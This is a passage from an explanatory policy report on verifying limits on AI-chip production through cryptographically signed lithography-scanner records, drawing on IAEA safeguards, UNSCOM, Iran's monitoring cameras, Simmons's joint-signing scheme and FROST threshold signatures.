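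The records also need a fixed format. If the unit reported the dose with three unnecessary decimal places, these would have 1,000 possible values and could hide almost ten bits. The parties should therefore agree how to round every figure, and the host's computer should send records at set times so that a slight delay cannot serve as a signal. These measures do not stop data from being hidden in the signature. The Americans would have read every message from the silos too, without detecting the data hidden in the signatures.

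### One valid signature per record

*Nuclear Command and Control* recommends replacing schemes such as DSA with one that uses no random number, such as the widely used RSA. In a small example of RSA, the public key is the pair 33 and 3. A signature on record 17 is valid if its cube leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 33. The signature 8 passes, since 8³ = 512 leaves 17, and no other number from 0 to 32 does. Because each record has only one valid signature, the unit cannot convey anything through its choice of signature. Some versions of RSA add random data to the record before signing, and an agreement would have to exclude them.

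A rule that tells the unit how to choose its random number is much weaker. Ed25519, a popular modern scheme, is deterministic. It calculates the number from the private key and the record by a fixed formula, so an honest unit always gives the same signature on the same record. But the verification test also accepts signatures made with other numbers. The host would need the private key to check whether the unit followed the formula, and that key would also let it forge signatures.

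Asking the unit to sign the same record twice would not help much, because dishonest firmware could choose the number by its own secret formula and still give the same answer both times. The unit could in principle attach a mathematical proof that it had followed the rule, but such proofs usually contain random numbers, which could also hide data. A scheme in which the public test accepts only one signature per record is safer.

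Even then, the unit generates its key pair at random. In the 1990s the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung showed that a device could hide its private key inside its RSA public key, in a form that only the device's designer could read, while the public key looked ordinary to the host. A unit could also occasionally fail to sign on purpose, leaking one bit with each apparent fault, though frequent failures would attract attention.

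### Randomness from the host

If a scheme needs random numbers, the host can supply part of each one. In the ElGamal example, the unit secretly picks 6 and gives the host 5⁶ mod 23 = 8. The host sends its own random number, say 9, only after it receives the 8. The unit has to sign with the sum, 15. The first part of the signature must therefore be 8 × 5⁹ mod 23, which is 19, and the host can check this without learning the 6. The complete signature on record 17 is (19, 4).

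The unit cannot steer the result, because it committed to the 6 before it received the 9. The host must not learn the 6, since anyone who knows the full random number behind a signature can calculate the device key. The method closes both the fast and the slow channel if the host counts every exchange the unit breaks off. Otherwise the unit could keep breaking off exchanges until it received a suitable number.

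This requires a live exchange for each of the 720 records a month. It would be simpler for the host to contribute randomness once, when the unit creates its device key, and for the unit to sign with a scheme that allows only one valid signature per record. A scheme that Dan Boneh, Ben Lynn and Hovav Shacham published in 2001 has this property and would suit this well. Its public key has the same simple form as in the ElGamal example, so the host could check that the unit had included the host's randomness. That randomness would also protect against a unit whose own source of randomness was deliberately weak.

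### Totals instead of details

None of these methods conceals the contents of the agreed record. To keep those secret, the parties would have to report less. If the unit signed only a monthly total of 57,600 exposures, a rival would learn nothing about night shifts, breakdowns or the dose for a new layer. A total for the whole country would also hide the differences between fabs, and would be enough if the agreement set a national limit.

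The drawback of declaring only monthly totals is that other governments could no longer compare the declaration with what they know about particular hours. In the earlier example, the host falsely reported 300 idle hours, and independent evidence about five random hours had a 93 percent chance of exposing it. That check needs hourly records. A monthly total doesn't show which hours were reported idle, so a recording of one busy hour wouldn't contradict it.

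As a compromise, the host could send only the hash of each hourly record on time, along with a signed total at the end of the month. It would keep the records and disclose the hours that other governments asked about. Because the hashes would already have fixed each record's contents, the chance of exposure would still be 93 percent, and the host would have disclosed only five hours out of 720. The other governments should also request some hours at random, so that the host can't tell from their requests exactly when they had been watching.

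A hash alone would not keep a wafer count secret. The count for one hour lies between 0 and 142, so a rival who could guess the other fields would need at most 143 attempts to find the record that matched the hash. Each record needs a long random number to make guessing impractical. The host should supply this number, because a unit that chose its own could leak data by trying different numbers until the hash contained the bits it had to convey.

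Mask identifiers are harder to hide, because enforcing a limit on AI chips requires someone to know which masks are used to make them. The unit could record only "AI chip" or "other" and keep a total for each, but someone would still have to list which category each mask belongs to and check the list against real designs. The host's rivals would not accept a list that the host had compiled alone, and the host's fabs would not want to show those designs to a rival.

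## Keys held by an international inspectorate

Whoever sorts masks into "AI chip" and "other" has to be acceptable to both the fab and the rivals of the fab's government. An international inspectorate could sort the masks in confidence and also hold the keys. If it had full custody, its staff would set up each signing unit, certify the device key, approve the unit's firmware, decide on revocation and receive the signed records.

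### The case for an inspectorate

An inspectorate has three advantages as a key holder, though each is smaller than it looks. It sells no scanners, answers to many states and has a mandate to judge compliance.

An international inspectorate doesn't sell scanners, so it cannot lose an order by reporting a Chinese fab. But it needs money, staff and equipment from governments. The United States alone pays about a quarter of the regular budget of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites. An inspectorate also needs host countries to let it in, so it may be tempted to accept a doubtful explanation for a replaced signing unit to avoid being expelled, much as a vendor might to avoid losing an order.

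Answering to many states seems to make a body more believable. In *Witness for the Prosecution*, Ifft points to Iraq, where the United States alleged weapons programmes before the 2003 invasion and nobody found the weapons afterwards. He concludes that most of the world will now believe a respected international body over any single country. He also notes that many small states cannot assess technical evidence themselves and rely on such bodies to do so. But these organisations can be slow, because they tend to have large memberships and cumbersome procedures, and some decide by consensus. The IAEA's Board of Governors, for example, usually meets about five times a year. The inspectorate's staff would therefore have to be able to revoke a stolen key at once and justify the decision later.

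The mandate to judge is the weakest of the three. Ifft separates monitoring, which is gathering data, from verification, which is a political judgement about compliance. Inspection teams under the US-Soviet treaties could report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". In multilateral agreements, a council or conference of member states judges compliance, and others may ignore its judgement. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council in 2003, but the Security Council had taken no action when Ifft wrote. An inspectorate with scanner keys could establish that a record was genuine, but its member states would still decide how to respond.

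### How the IAEA authenticates cameras and seals

The IAEA has more experience than anyone else in running signing devices inside facilities whose owners it may not trust. By 2016 it was using over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals, according to *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016). The cameras take still pictures at intervals from one second to ten minutes or more, and inspectors compare the pictures with what the operator has declared.

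An IAEA handbook from around 2011 describes a camera design in which a sealed core contains the sensitive electronics and keys. Others can replace parts outside the core without affecting the authenticity of the pictures. A scanner's signing unit would need the same separation, since vendor engineers work on the machine all the time.

The agency's electronic seal is a loop of optical fibre attached to a box. The box sends a pulse of light around the loop about eight times a second and records when anyone opens or closes the loop. A web of fine wire lines the inside of the housing to detect drilling. If someone opens the housing, the seal erases its keys. A separate battery, which lasts about ten years, keeps power available for the erasure. The facility's staff may attach a seal themselves, as long as an inspector checks it before anyone removes it.

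The agency also controls how its instruments get their keys. *The IAEA's Universal Instrument Token* (Naumann and Schwier, 2014) describes a small signing device that usually plugs into a measuring instrument's USB port. The agency's enrolment tools generate the private keys, and its internal certification authority certifies the public ones. If a tool created a key outside the token, whoever ran the tool could keep a copy.

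A design from Sandia National Laboratories avoids that risk by creating the key inside the device. *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, by Coram, Hymel and colleagues, describes a battery-powered monitor attached to a container of nuclear material. The monitor generates its key pair in a secure place, such as the inspectorate's headquarters. The inspectorate controls a machine there, the "Signing Authority", which certifies the public key before the monitor goes to the facility.

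An earlier version left out the Signing Authority. The monitor sent its public key through the facility's network, where the operator could replace it with its own. The operator could then alter and re-sign each message without the inspectorate noticing. The replacement fails when the Signing Authority's signature is attached. If someone breaks into the monitor, it destroys its keys and switches to a default key, which alerts the inspectorate.

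None of this helps if the sensor's input is false. A camera will sign a picture of a photograph held in front of its lens, a trick the IAEA was developing a laser rangefinder to detect. Similarly, a scanner's signing unit will sign a figure from a bypassed wafer counter.

### Who reads the data, and who shares the equipment

The IAEA generally does not give states detailed data from its own instruments, even data about their own facilities, because an operator who knew exactly what an instrument had measured could learn its errors and exploit them. If the counter on scanner SN-0417 missed one wafer in 200, for example, a host that knew this could expose 60,300 wafers while the counter read just below the limit of 60,000. Such errors matter greatly for plutonium, since a few kilograms are enough for a bomb, but 300 extra wafers are trivial compared with the excess of 42,240 in the April example.

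The host's strongest protection against espionage was to read every record before it left the country, which conflicts with the IAEA's rule. An inspectorate for fabs could probably allow this if it shared data in the same order as the IAEA. Under a system introduced in 2009, the agency's computer releases shared data only after the operator or state submits an encrypted declaration. Coram and colleagues suggest a similar delay, in which the operator receives the old encryption key after the inspectorate and the device have agreed on a new one. For a scanner, the host could sign its own hourly wafer count before the unit showed it the record. A host that had fitted a bypass to the wafer counter would then have to declare 80 wafers without knowing whether the unit had counted 80 or 142.

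Some equipment serves the operator or another inspectorate as well as the IAEA, such as an operator-owned network of neutron detectors in a plutonium plant. IAEA guidance requires the head of its safeguards department to approve each such arrangement, after an analysis of how someone could defeat the equipment in that use. It also calls for the agency to take part early in the design, because adding authentication later is harder. The same would apply to scanners, since ASML could design a signing unit into a new model far more easily than it could add one to a machine that has been running for 15 years.

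In the European Union, the IAEA works alongside Euratom, the regional nuclear inspectorate run by the European Commission. *Containment and Surveillance* (2021) notes that the Commission may deal directly with the companies that run the facilities, whereas the IAEA must go through governments. *The Security Plan for the joint EURATOM/IAEA Remote Monitoring Network* (Stronkhorst, Levert and colleagues, 2014) describes shared monitoring networks that are generally isolated from the operators' computers and send data every day to both Luxembourg and Vienna. If one inspectorate lost or suppressed a record, the other would still have a copy. But both may depend on the same instruments, in which case a hidden flaw in a camera would affect both.

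### Whose equipment goes into the fab

The host distrusts a signing unit that inspectors bring because it may contain a transmitter, and inspectors distrust one that the host supplies because it may sign whatever the host wants. Either side could alter the unit while checking it. Once the host has had a unit in its laboratory for a week, for example, the inspectorate can no longer be sure that the unit is as it was when it left the factory.

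The IAEA mostly brings its own equipment, but member states develop much of it. According to Richter, Rosenstock and colleagues (2004), the electronic seal came from a German programme that supports the agency, with Euratom taking part. Sandia, which designed the container monitor, also works on US nuclear weapons. This dependence is hard to avoid, because the IAEA repeatedly searched the open market for surveillance systems and found none it could use without costly changes. Beijing would not see a signing unit from an American weapons laboratory as neutral just because an international inspector had brought it.

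The United States, Russia and the IAEA faced the same problem between 1996 and 2002, when they worked on ways to check plutonium from dismantled weapons. The plutonium's owner could not let inspectors see the detailed measurements, and inspectors could not rely on a detector that the owner controlled. Engineers put the detector behind a barrier that showed only whether the item passed or failed. They demonstrated the idea, but no one ever used it to verify an agreement.

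Dismantling a random sample of signing units helps the host look for hidden transmitters, and it can protect the inspectorate too. From a batch of 30 identical units, the host could open ten and the inspectorate another ten before they install the rest. They have to draw the sample after both have had access to the batch, then keep the unopened units in a store that neither can enter alone.

### The UN Special Commission in Iraq

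An inspectorate can also become a cover for a member state's spying. The UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its experts and continued to pay them. UNSCOM had no satellites or codebreakers, so it also relied on governments for intelligence.

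By 1996 UNSCOM believed that Iraq's security services were moving evidence before inspectors arrived. With the approval of UNSCOM's leaders, small teams began recording Iraqi radio traffic, hoping to overhear the orders. UNSCOM could not decode the recordings alone and asked Israel, Britain and the United States for help. Scott Ritter, an American who led many inspections, later said that the United States took over this work in 1998 with automatic equipment and stopped sharing most of the results.

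A second operation apparently took place without their knowledge. In March 1999 The Washington Post reported, citing US officials and documents, that American intelligence had exploited the system that carried pictures by radio from UNSCOM's cameras to Baghdad. Antennas hidden in the system's relay stations intercepted Iraqi military communications, and some of the technicians who installed and maintained the system worked for US intelligence.

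Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying, and these reports made the accusation hard to dismiss. Iraq had already stopped cooperating and the inspectors had left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, so the reports did not end the inspections. But UNSCOM never went back, and a year later the Security Council replaced it with a commission whose staff were UN employees. Its chairman, Hans Blix, accepted tips from governments but refused to give them intelligence in return.

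UNSCOM's relay stations would still have listened to the Iraqi army even if every camera image had been genuine and signed with perfectly protected keys. An inspectorate's keys therefore don't protect the host from the equipment around them. Sending scanner records through the host's own computer removes the need for a foreign relay, but a member state that lent the inspectorate an engineer to write the unit's firmware could still add a hidden channel without the director knowing.

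A spying scandal would also spread further than UNSCOM's did, because UNSCOM worked in only one country. If an inspectorate certified scanners everywhere, spying at a single fab would give every host a reason to reject its certificates.

### Iran's cameras

An inspectorate can do little with signed data that it can't collect, as the IAEA's experience in Iran shows. In February 2021 Iran stopped the additional monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. Under a temporary arrangement, the IAEA's cameras kept recording, but the recordings stayed in Iran. Iran threatened to erase them if the United States did not lift its sanctions within three months. It extended the arrangement for a month and then let it lapse. In September 2021 it allowed inspectors to service the cameras and replace their memory cards, and the two sides stored the cards in Iran under joint seals.

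In the meantime, an attack that Iran blamed on Israel had damaged a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, destroying one of the agency's four cameras there and badly damaging another. When Iran showed inspectors the remains, the destroyed camera's memory was missing. Iranian officials suggested that the attackers might have used the cameras, but the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, dismissed the idea as absurd. In December the agency nevertheless let Iranian security officials examine a sample camera with inspectors present, so that it could install replacements.

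In June 2022 the IAEA's board criticised Iran, and Iran responded by removing 27 cameras. It also removed a device that measured uranium enrichment at Natanz, which the agency had first used there in January 2016, according to Fournier. About 40 cameras remained because Iran's basic safeguards agreement required them. The agency later installed some new cameras in centrifuge workshops but did not get their recordings either. It has since concluded that it can't reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran produced.

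Matters worsened after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran passed a law suspending cooperation, and the remaining inspectors left in early July. Some later returned to undamaged facilities. In November 2025 the agency reported that since the attacks it had been unable to check Iran's stock of roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That month the board demanded information about the stock, and Iran declared an end to its September agreement with Grossi on resuming inspections.

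The keys may have worked as intended. If Iran had handed over an edited recording, the agency could have detected the change. But an inspectorate can't use keys to force a host to hand over a recording, and a recording kept only in the host's country can be destroyed in an explosion. Between February 2021 and June 2022, the cameras recorded for about 470 days while the agency saw none of the restricted pictures. A scanner running at 142 wafers an hour could make 1.6 million exposures in that time. Sending a hash abroad every hour would have made later changes to each record detectable, but it would not have revealed the wafer counts.

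The 40 cameras that remained in 2022 suggest that the legal basis matters. Iran treated the extra monitoring as voluntary and withdrew it when it got no sanctions relief, but largely left the compulsory cameras alone until the war. An agreement on AI chips should therefore make delivery of the records a binding duty with a deadline, and specify the consequence of missing it. For example, it could count a scanner with no delivered records as running at full speed. SN-0417 would then use up its April limit of 60,000 exposures in a little under 18 days.

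### Running the keys without the vendor

An inspectorate could by itself write and approve the firmware of a separate signing unit. It would depend on the scanner's vendor, ASML, for figures from the scanner's own software, as any other outsider would. If the inspectorate also recorded the hash of that software, each routine update would look like tampering until ASML confirmed the update.

The alternative is to measure the work from outside, as the IAEA often does. At research reactors, it calculates the power from the temperature and flow of the cooling water instead of reading the operator's controls. At some reactors that refuel while running, its radiation detectors count passing spent fuel bundles and record their direction. The IAEA can do this because heat and radiation are hard to separate from the activity it wants to measure.

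Wafers are hard to hide in the same way, because each has to enter and leave the scanner. A sensor at the opening could count 102,240 wafers in April whatever the scanner's software reported. Seals on the other panels would stop the host from using another way in. The inspectorate would still have to agree with the host on how to treat test wafers, and any panel that ASML's engineers opened for repairs would need a new seal. The inspectorate would also be wise to compare the count with the scanner's electricity use, in case someone had learned to fool the sensor.

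Such a system could check a limit on total exposures, but it could not measure the dose reliably, and masks would be hard to identify because the host could mislabel them or their containers. Distinguishing AI chips from telephone chips would therefore still require the vendor's help or regular visits by inspectors. The vendor could also obstruct the system by refusing to service a scanner with foreign sensors attached, or by claiming that the sensors disturbed the machine. The vendor's home state would probably have to order it to cooperate.

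An inspectorate independent of the vendor would also have to pay for upkeep. According to the IAEA handbook, replacement of the agency's older cameras was expected to begin in 2012 and last until 2020. If researchers found a flaw in a signing unit that no update could fix, a similarly slow replacement would leave many fabs with unreliable units for years.

### Candidates for the role

No existing international body has a mandate to hold the signing keys. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that superintelligence projects might eventually need something like the IAEA, but the IAEA's statute covers atomic energy. States could create a new organisation, though that might take years. The test-ban organisation in Vienna, which certifies the keys of monitoring stations, still has only provisional status because its 1996 treaty has not entered into force.

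The draft by Scher and colleagues offers the most developed candidate. It gives the United States and China the leading role on its Executive Council, on the grounds that no agreement can work without them and that fewer decision-makers can adapt it faster. The Council could admit other powerful states later. The draft's technical body could certify scanner keys and examine the records. The two leading states could each make their own checks as well, which the draft explicitly supports.

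The obvious objection is that the United States and China would dominate the inspectorate. If the Council had to approve each revocation unanimously, China could block revocations against Chinese fabs, and the United States could do the same for American ones. South Korea, where Samsung is based, would have no such protection, and neither would Japan or the Netherlands, where the main scanner vendors are based. The United States and China could also agree to ignore each other's small violations while enforcing the rules strictly against everyone else.

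Public-key signatures would make such a bargain harder to hide, because every member state could check the records itself. The voting rule matters too. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can request a short-notice inspection of another, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. If the staff's decisions on keys took effect under the same rule, no member could block a revocation alone. The Council might still appoint a compliant director, so the other states would need some say in that appointment.

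Any candidate must also be able to work in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. China claims Taiwan and opposes its membership of international bodies. Taiwan lost its IAEA membership in the early 1970s, but the agency has continued to inspect nuclear facilities there under an arrangement that involves the United States. An inspectorate with China on its governing council would have to negotiate something similar before it could certify scanners at TSMC's main fabs.

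If a global body proved too slow, the United States and China could copy Argentina and Brazil, which set up a joint nuclear inspectorate in 1991 after years of rivalry. Inspectors from each country visit the other's facilities, and the IAEA conducts its own inspections in both.

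## Several parties sign each record

Argentina and Brazil's joint body and the IAEA check the same sites, so the two countries don't have to agree on one inspector they both trust. Scanner records could work in a similar way if several parties signed each one. A government that distrusted one signer could still rely on another. But any party whose signature was required could block a record by refusing to sign it.

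### Simmons's three channels

*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) proposed joint signing for seismic sensors that would detect secret nuclear tests. Each party adds its own "authentication channel" to the sensor's data and has to trust only that part of the system.

The idea grew out of a weakness in an earlier design. The United States would have put a seismometer and a signing unit in a borehole in the Soviet Union, and only Washington would have known the private key. Simmons explains in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* that this would have been enough if Washington meant to respond alone, as it did in 1962 when it resumed atmospheric tests after the Soviet Union had broken a moratorium. But it would not have persuaded the United Nations, because the Soviet Union could have claimed that Washington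 had used its key to forge any incriminating message.

Simmons's solution involves the host, the monitoring state and at least one arbiter, who settles disputes. It works as follows.

1. Each party builds its own signing unit, with a private key that only it knows, and gives everyone the matching public key.
2. One party's unit takes the seismic data, adds the station number, date and message number, and transforms the result with its private key.
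3. The other units do the same in turn, each working on the output of the one before.
4. A reader reverses the steps with the public keys. If the expected station number and date appear at the end, the message went through every unit.

Simmons also considered a single key made from random parts, one from each party, so that nobody knew the whole key. The scheme was logically sound, but he gave it up because of practical difficulties over trust in the equipment. With separate channels, the parties don't have to use the same algorithm.

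### How well his claims hold

Simmons claims that an undetectable forgery requires all the parties to take part. This is mathematically correct, since a forger needs every private key. But all the units sit on the host's territory, and a host that extracted the keys from the two foreign units could forge messages alone. The borehole offered good protection against this. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, the sensors sat in a steel tube under concrete, and the seismometers themselves would probably have detected anyone trying to reach them. A scanner can't be buried in concrete, because engineers have to open it regularly.

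He also assumes that cheating can affect only the data, not what the sensor measures. If three signing units in a fab all read the same wafer counter, a host that fits a bypass to the counter will get three valid signatures on a false count. Giving each unit its own sensor would help.

His other main claim is that no party acting alone can reduce the others' confidence that the data is authentic. Even if the host publishes its private key and says that anyone could have forged the records, a forger would still need the other two keys. This is an improvement on host custody, where a claim of theft could cast doubt on a whole month of records.

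Two parties acting together can do more damage. If the host and the arbiter both published their keys, the monitoring state would hold the only remaining secret and could forge a complete message. It would still know which messages were genuine but could not convince anyone else. Simmons thinks such a conspiracy improbable, and notes that it would leave the monitor no worse off than the earlier design did. For scanners, the conspirators might be a host and a vendor that had helped it cheat. Messages that other governments had already received would keep most of their value, because nobody could have forged them while the keys were still secret.

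The claim also covers only the authenticity of data that arrives. Any party can still switch off its unit.

### Sharing a single key

Simmons's units work one after another. A modern system could instead place separate signatures on the same record, so a reader could check each one even if another was missing. The alternative is a threshold signature, a single signature that several parties make together from shares of one private key.

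Threshold signatures build on secret sharing, which George Blakley and Adi Shamir invented independently in 1979. In Shamir's version, a straight line implements a 2-of-3 rule. Suppose the private key is 7 and all secret numbers are remainders after division by 11. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line 7 + 3*x*. The host receives the height of the line at *x* = 1, which is 10. The inspectorate receives the height at 2, which is 13, or 2 (mod 11). The vendor receives the height at 3, which is 16, or 5 (mod 11).

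Two points determine a line, so any two parties can work out its height at *x* = 0, which is the key. The host and the inspectorate calculate 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, or 7 (mod 11). One share alone reveals nothing about the key, because each of the 11 possible keys has a line through that point. A 3-of-*n* rule uses a curve that three points determine.

The dealer is a weakness because it knows the key. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) notes that everyone has to trust the dealer to choose good random numbers, keep them secret and delete them afterwards. Rival states would struggle to agree on a dealer, but they don't need one if each party draws its own line.

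| Party | Its secret line | Height at 1 (for the host) | Height at 2 (for the inspectorate) | Height at 3 (for the vendor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | 2 + *x* | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Inspectorate | 4 + 9*x* | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Vendor | 1 + 4*x* | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Total (mod 11) | 7 + 3*x* | 10 | 2 | 5 |

Each party sends the others only the heights meant for them and adds up the heights it receives. The totals are the same shares as before. The key is the sum of 2, 4 and 1, but no party knows all three numbers, so nobody knows that it is 7. Each party then raises 2 to the power of its own secret number and publishes the remainder after division by 23. The published remainders are 4, 16 and 2. Their product is 128, which leaves a remainder of 13 after division by 23, so the public key is 13. Real protocols also check that the heights each party sends lie on a single line.

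### How FROST makes a signature

Using the shares to sign must not reveal the key either. In FROST, the signers exchange messages in two rounds. Under the 2-of-3 rule, the host and the inspectorate can sign a record without the vendor.

1. Each signer picks two secret random numbers and publishes 2 raised to each of them (mod 23). The host picks 4 and 1 and publishes 16 and 2. The inspectorate picks 3 and 5 and publishes 8 and 9.
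2. A coordinator, which needs no secrets, sends both signers the record and the four published numbers.
3. Hashing these together gives a multiplier for each signer, say 3 for the host and 2 for the inspectorate. The host combines its random numbers into 4 + 3 × 1 = 7, and the inspectorate combines its own into 3 + 2 × 5 = 13, or 2 (mod 11).
4. Anyone can calculate the first part of the signature from the published numbers: 16 × 2³ × 8 × 9² = 6 (mod 23).
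5. A hash of this 6, the public key and the record gives another number, say 4.
6. The host calculates 7 + 4 × (2 × 10) = 87, or 10 (mod 11). The inspectorate calculates 2 − 4 × 2 = −6, or 5.
7. The coordinator adds 10 and 5 to get 15, or 4 (mod 11). The signature is (6, 4).

A verifier needs only the public key, 13, and checks that

2⁴ = 6 × 13⁴ (mod 23)

Both sides leave a remainder of 16. The key 7 never appears in the procedure, and the random numbers keep the signers from working out each other's shares. The multipliers in step 3 tie those random numbers to one record and one group of signers, which blocks a forgery attack that worked on earlier schemes of this type.

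### What a shared key conceals

A FROST signature looks like one from a single signer, which is convenient for a website or a bank but awkward for an arms-control agreement. If the vendor and the inspectorate framed the host under a 2-of-3 rule, their forgery would look the same as a record the host had signed, and the host could not prove that it had taken no part. Separate signatures avoid this problem because they show who signed each record.

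Separate signatures also spread the technical risk. Connolly and colleagues say that FROST is not designed to withstand quantum computers, and a scanner may run for decades. If each party used a different scheme, a breakthrough against one would leave the others secure. FROST is also fairly new, and cryptographers are still working on its variants. For example, *From TS-SUF-2 to TS-SUF-4* (2026) proposes security enhancements for FROST2, a faster version.

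FROST signatures depend on random numbers, which gives a host worried about hidden channels another reason to be wary. Connolly and colleagues warn that deriving these numbers by a fixed formula would let an attacker recover the key. The scheme by Boneh, Lynn and Shacham would be a better choice, because it also works with key shares and permits only one valid signature per record.

The main benefits of a shared key are a single short signature and a single public key. With only three or four signers, separate signatures add little burden, so they seem the better choice for scanner records. They also let governments change the quorum later without creating new keys, since verifiers can apply a different rule to the same keys. The quorum arithmetic is the same for a shared key and for separate signatures.

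### Counting coalitions

Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, it takes *k* parties to forge a record and *n* − *k* + 1 to block one, because the remaining *k* − 1 are too few to sign. If *n* stays the same, raising *k* by one means that forging a record takes one more party and blocking one takes one fewer.

A coalition that wants to frame the host must sign records that exaggerate how many exposures the tool made, and must do so without the host's help. To hide a violation, the host needs enough partners to sign records that understate the number of exposures.

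| Rule | Who could frame the host | Who could hide a violation | Who could block valid records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3: vendor, host, inspectorate | Vendor and inspectorate | Host and either of the others | Any two parties |
| 3-of-3: the same parties | Nobody | All three together | Any one party |
| 3-of-4: the same parties and a rival state | Vendor, inspectorate and rival | Host and any two of the others | Any two parties |

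The 2-of-3 rule has the same weakness as vendor custody. A vendor that wants to keep a large Chinese customer could sign false April records with the host, and the records would be valid without the inspectorate's signature. Under 3-of-3, the inspectorate could stop the forgery by refusing to sign. The other two parties also could not frame the host, because every record would need the host's signature and nobody else has its key.

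Adding a rival state under a 3-of-4 rule makes hiding a violation harder than it looks in the table. Two of the three possible coalitions include the rival, which normally wouldn't want to help the host cheat, though it might if the two states had agreed to overlook each other's violations. Without such a deal, the host would have to win over both the vendor and the inspectorate.

All these counts hold only if each party controls its own unit and nobody else's. If the vendor builds the host's unit or writes its firmware, the vendor may be able to sign for both itself and the host, whatever the agreement says.

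### When the vendor and the rival move together

Suppose the host is China, the rival is the United States, and the vendor is ASML. The US government can pressure ASML in several ways. In the worst case, ASML would sign or refuse as the US government wishes, giving that government effective control of two of the four signatures.

Framing the host under 3-of-4 takes signatures from Washington, the vendor and the inspectorate. If each independently had a one-in-ten chance of joining such a plot, the probability that all three would join is 1 in 1,000. If the vendor always followed Washington, the plot would depend on only two decisions, Washington's and the inspectorate's, and the probability would rise to 1 in 100. If Washington had also placed one of its own people where the inspectorate keeps its key, it could frame the host alone.

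The host has a harder time hiding a violation because it can no longer win over the vendor separately. The host and the inspectorate have only two signatures between them, so any false record would need Washington's consent.

The change matters most for obstruction, because any two parties can block a record under the 3-of-4 rule and Washington now controls two signatures. It alone could prevent every Chinese fab that uses ASML scanners from producing valid records. Adding the rival, which was meant to balance the system, in this case gives one government a veto. A 2-of-3 rule without the rival would avoid this, since the host and the inspectorate could still sign together.

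Negotiators should therefore count governments that can act independently rather than listed signers. They could also treat the vendor and the rival as one signer, so that a signature from either or both counts once. Secret sharing also allows unequal rules like this. In an example from *Nuclear Command and Control*, two cabinet ministers, three generals, or one minister and two generals can arm a weapon.

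One useful unequal rule would require signatures from the host and at least one of two outside signers, the inspectorate and a state outside both camps. Nobody could frame the host without its key. The host could block records, but it can already do that by cutting the power. The remaining risk is that the host persuades one outside signer to help hide a violation. A stricter version would require both outside signatures, but that would again let either signer block a record.

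### What a missing signature means

A rule that requires every signature protects best against forgery but is also the most likely to fail in daily use. If each of three units works 99 percent of the time and fails independently of the others, about 21 of April's 720 hourly records would lack at least one signature under a 3-of-3 rule. Under a 2-of-3 rule, a record would have too few signatures only about once in five months.

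A host could also use those 21 hours to hide exposures. At 142 wafers an hour, a scanner could make about 3,000 exposures in that time, or 5 percent of its monthly limit. A host that deliberately caused a few extra faults would be hard to distinguish from one that had them by chance.

A missing vendor signature might mean that the host attacked the vendor's unit, the unit broke down, or a government ordered the vendor to withhold the signature. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes monitoring devices that, like the IAEA's electronic seals, destroy their private key when they detect tampering. It is hard to tell from abroad whether an attack or a faulty sensor caused a device to destroy its key.

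When the parties sign separately, the record at least shows whose signature is missing. With FROST, if a chosen signer refuses, the attempt produces no signature. The coordinator can identify a party that sends a faulty share, but Connolly and colleagues leave it to the protocol's users to detect one that sends nothing. The coordinator can then try again with another group of signers under 2-of-3, but not under 3-of-3, where there is no other group.

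The pattern of failures may also help show who is responsible. If all the units share one power supply and stop signing together, the cause is probably the host or its electricity company. If only the vendor's unit stops, an inspector can check its seals and connections. Undamaged seals and a working unit would suggest that the vendor had withheld its signature. However, the inspector may take days to arrive, and the host has to let him in.

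Penalties for missing records become dangerous when every party must sign each record. An example is the rule that counts a scanner without valid records as running at full speed. An honest host runs SN-0417 at an average of 80 wafers an hour and makes 57,600 exposures in April, below the limit of 60,000. Each hour without a valid record adds 62 exposures that never happened. After 39 such hours the total exceeds 60,000, so a vendor acting on a government's orders could put an honest host in violation by withholding its signatures for less than two days.

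The penalty should therefore apply only when the host's own signature is missing or inspectors find that the host interfered with another unit. If another party's signature is missing, verifiers could accept the record provisionally and ask that party to explain. An agreement would have to limit the number of provisional records, or the parties would soon be operating under a 2-of-3 rule they had not chosen.

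### Hourly signatures or daily summaries

Computers can easily sign hourly records jointly. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, the test-ban sensors were expected to produce around 100 million bits of data a day. If a scanner's hourly record is 200 bytes long, the scanner would produce 38,400 bits a day, about 2,600 times less. A country with 300 scanners would produce 216,000 records a month, and three separate 64-byte signatures on each would add up to about 41 megabytes.

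People could not sign every record themselves. At one minute per record, the work would take each signing party 3,600 hours a month, or more than 20 full-time staff. Signing would have to be automatic, and an automatic signature is only as reliable as the information behind it. If an inspectorate's computer in Vienna signs whatever the host sends, its signature confirms only that a record arrived. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check what they sign so that nobody can use them to sign arbitrary messages.

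Several signers may also check less carefully than one. The US Air Force once assumed that if one person misses an error one time in ten, five people will all miss it only one time in 100,000. *Nuclear Command and Control* recounts how an Air Force crew mistakenly flew six live nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana in 2007. The handlers had an outdated schedule, and the ground crew did not look through the missiles' glass portholes. The driver reported the identification numbers to a control centre, where nobody checked them, and the navigator inspected only the wing without live warheads. The aircraft then stood unguarded for nine hours. Each person had relied on the others, and an inspectorate, a vendor and a rival state could easily do the same when checking 216,000 routine records.

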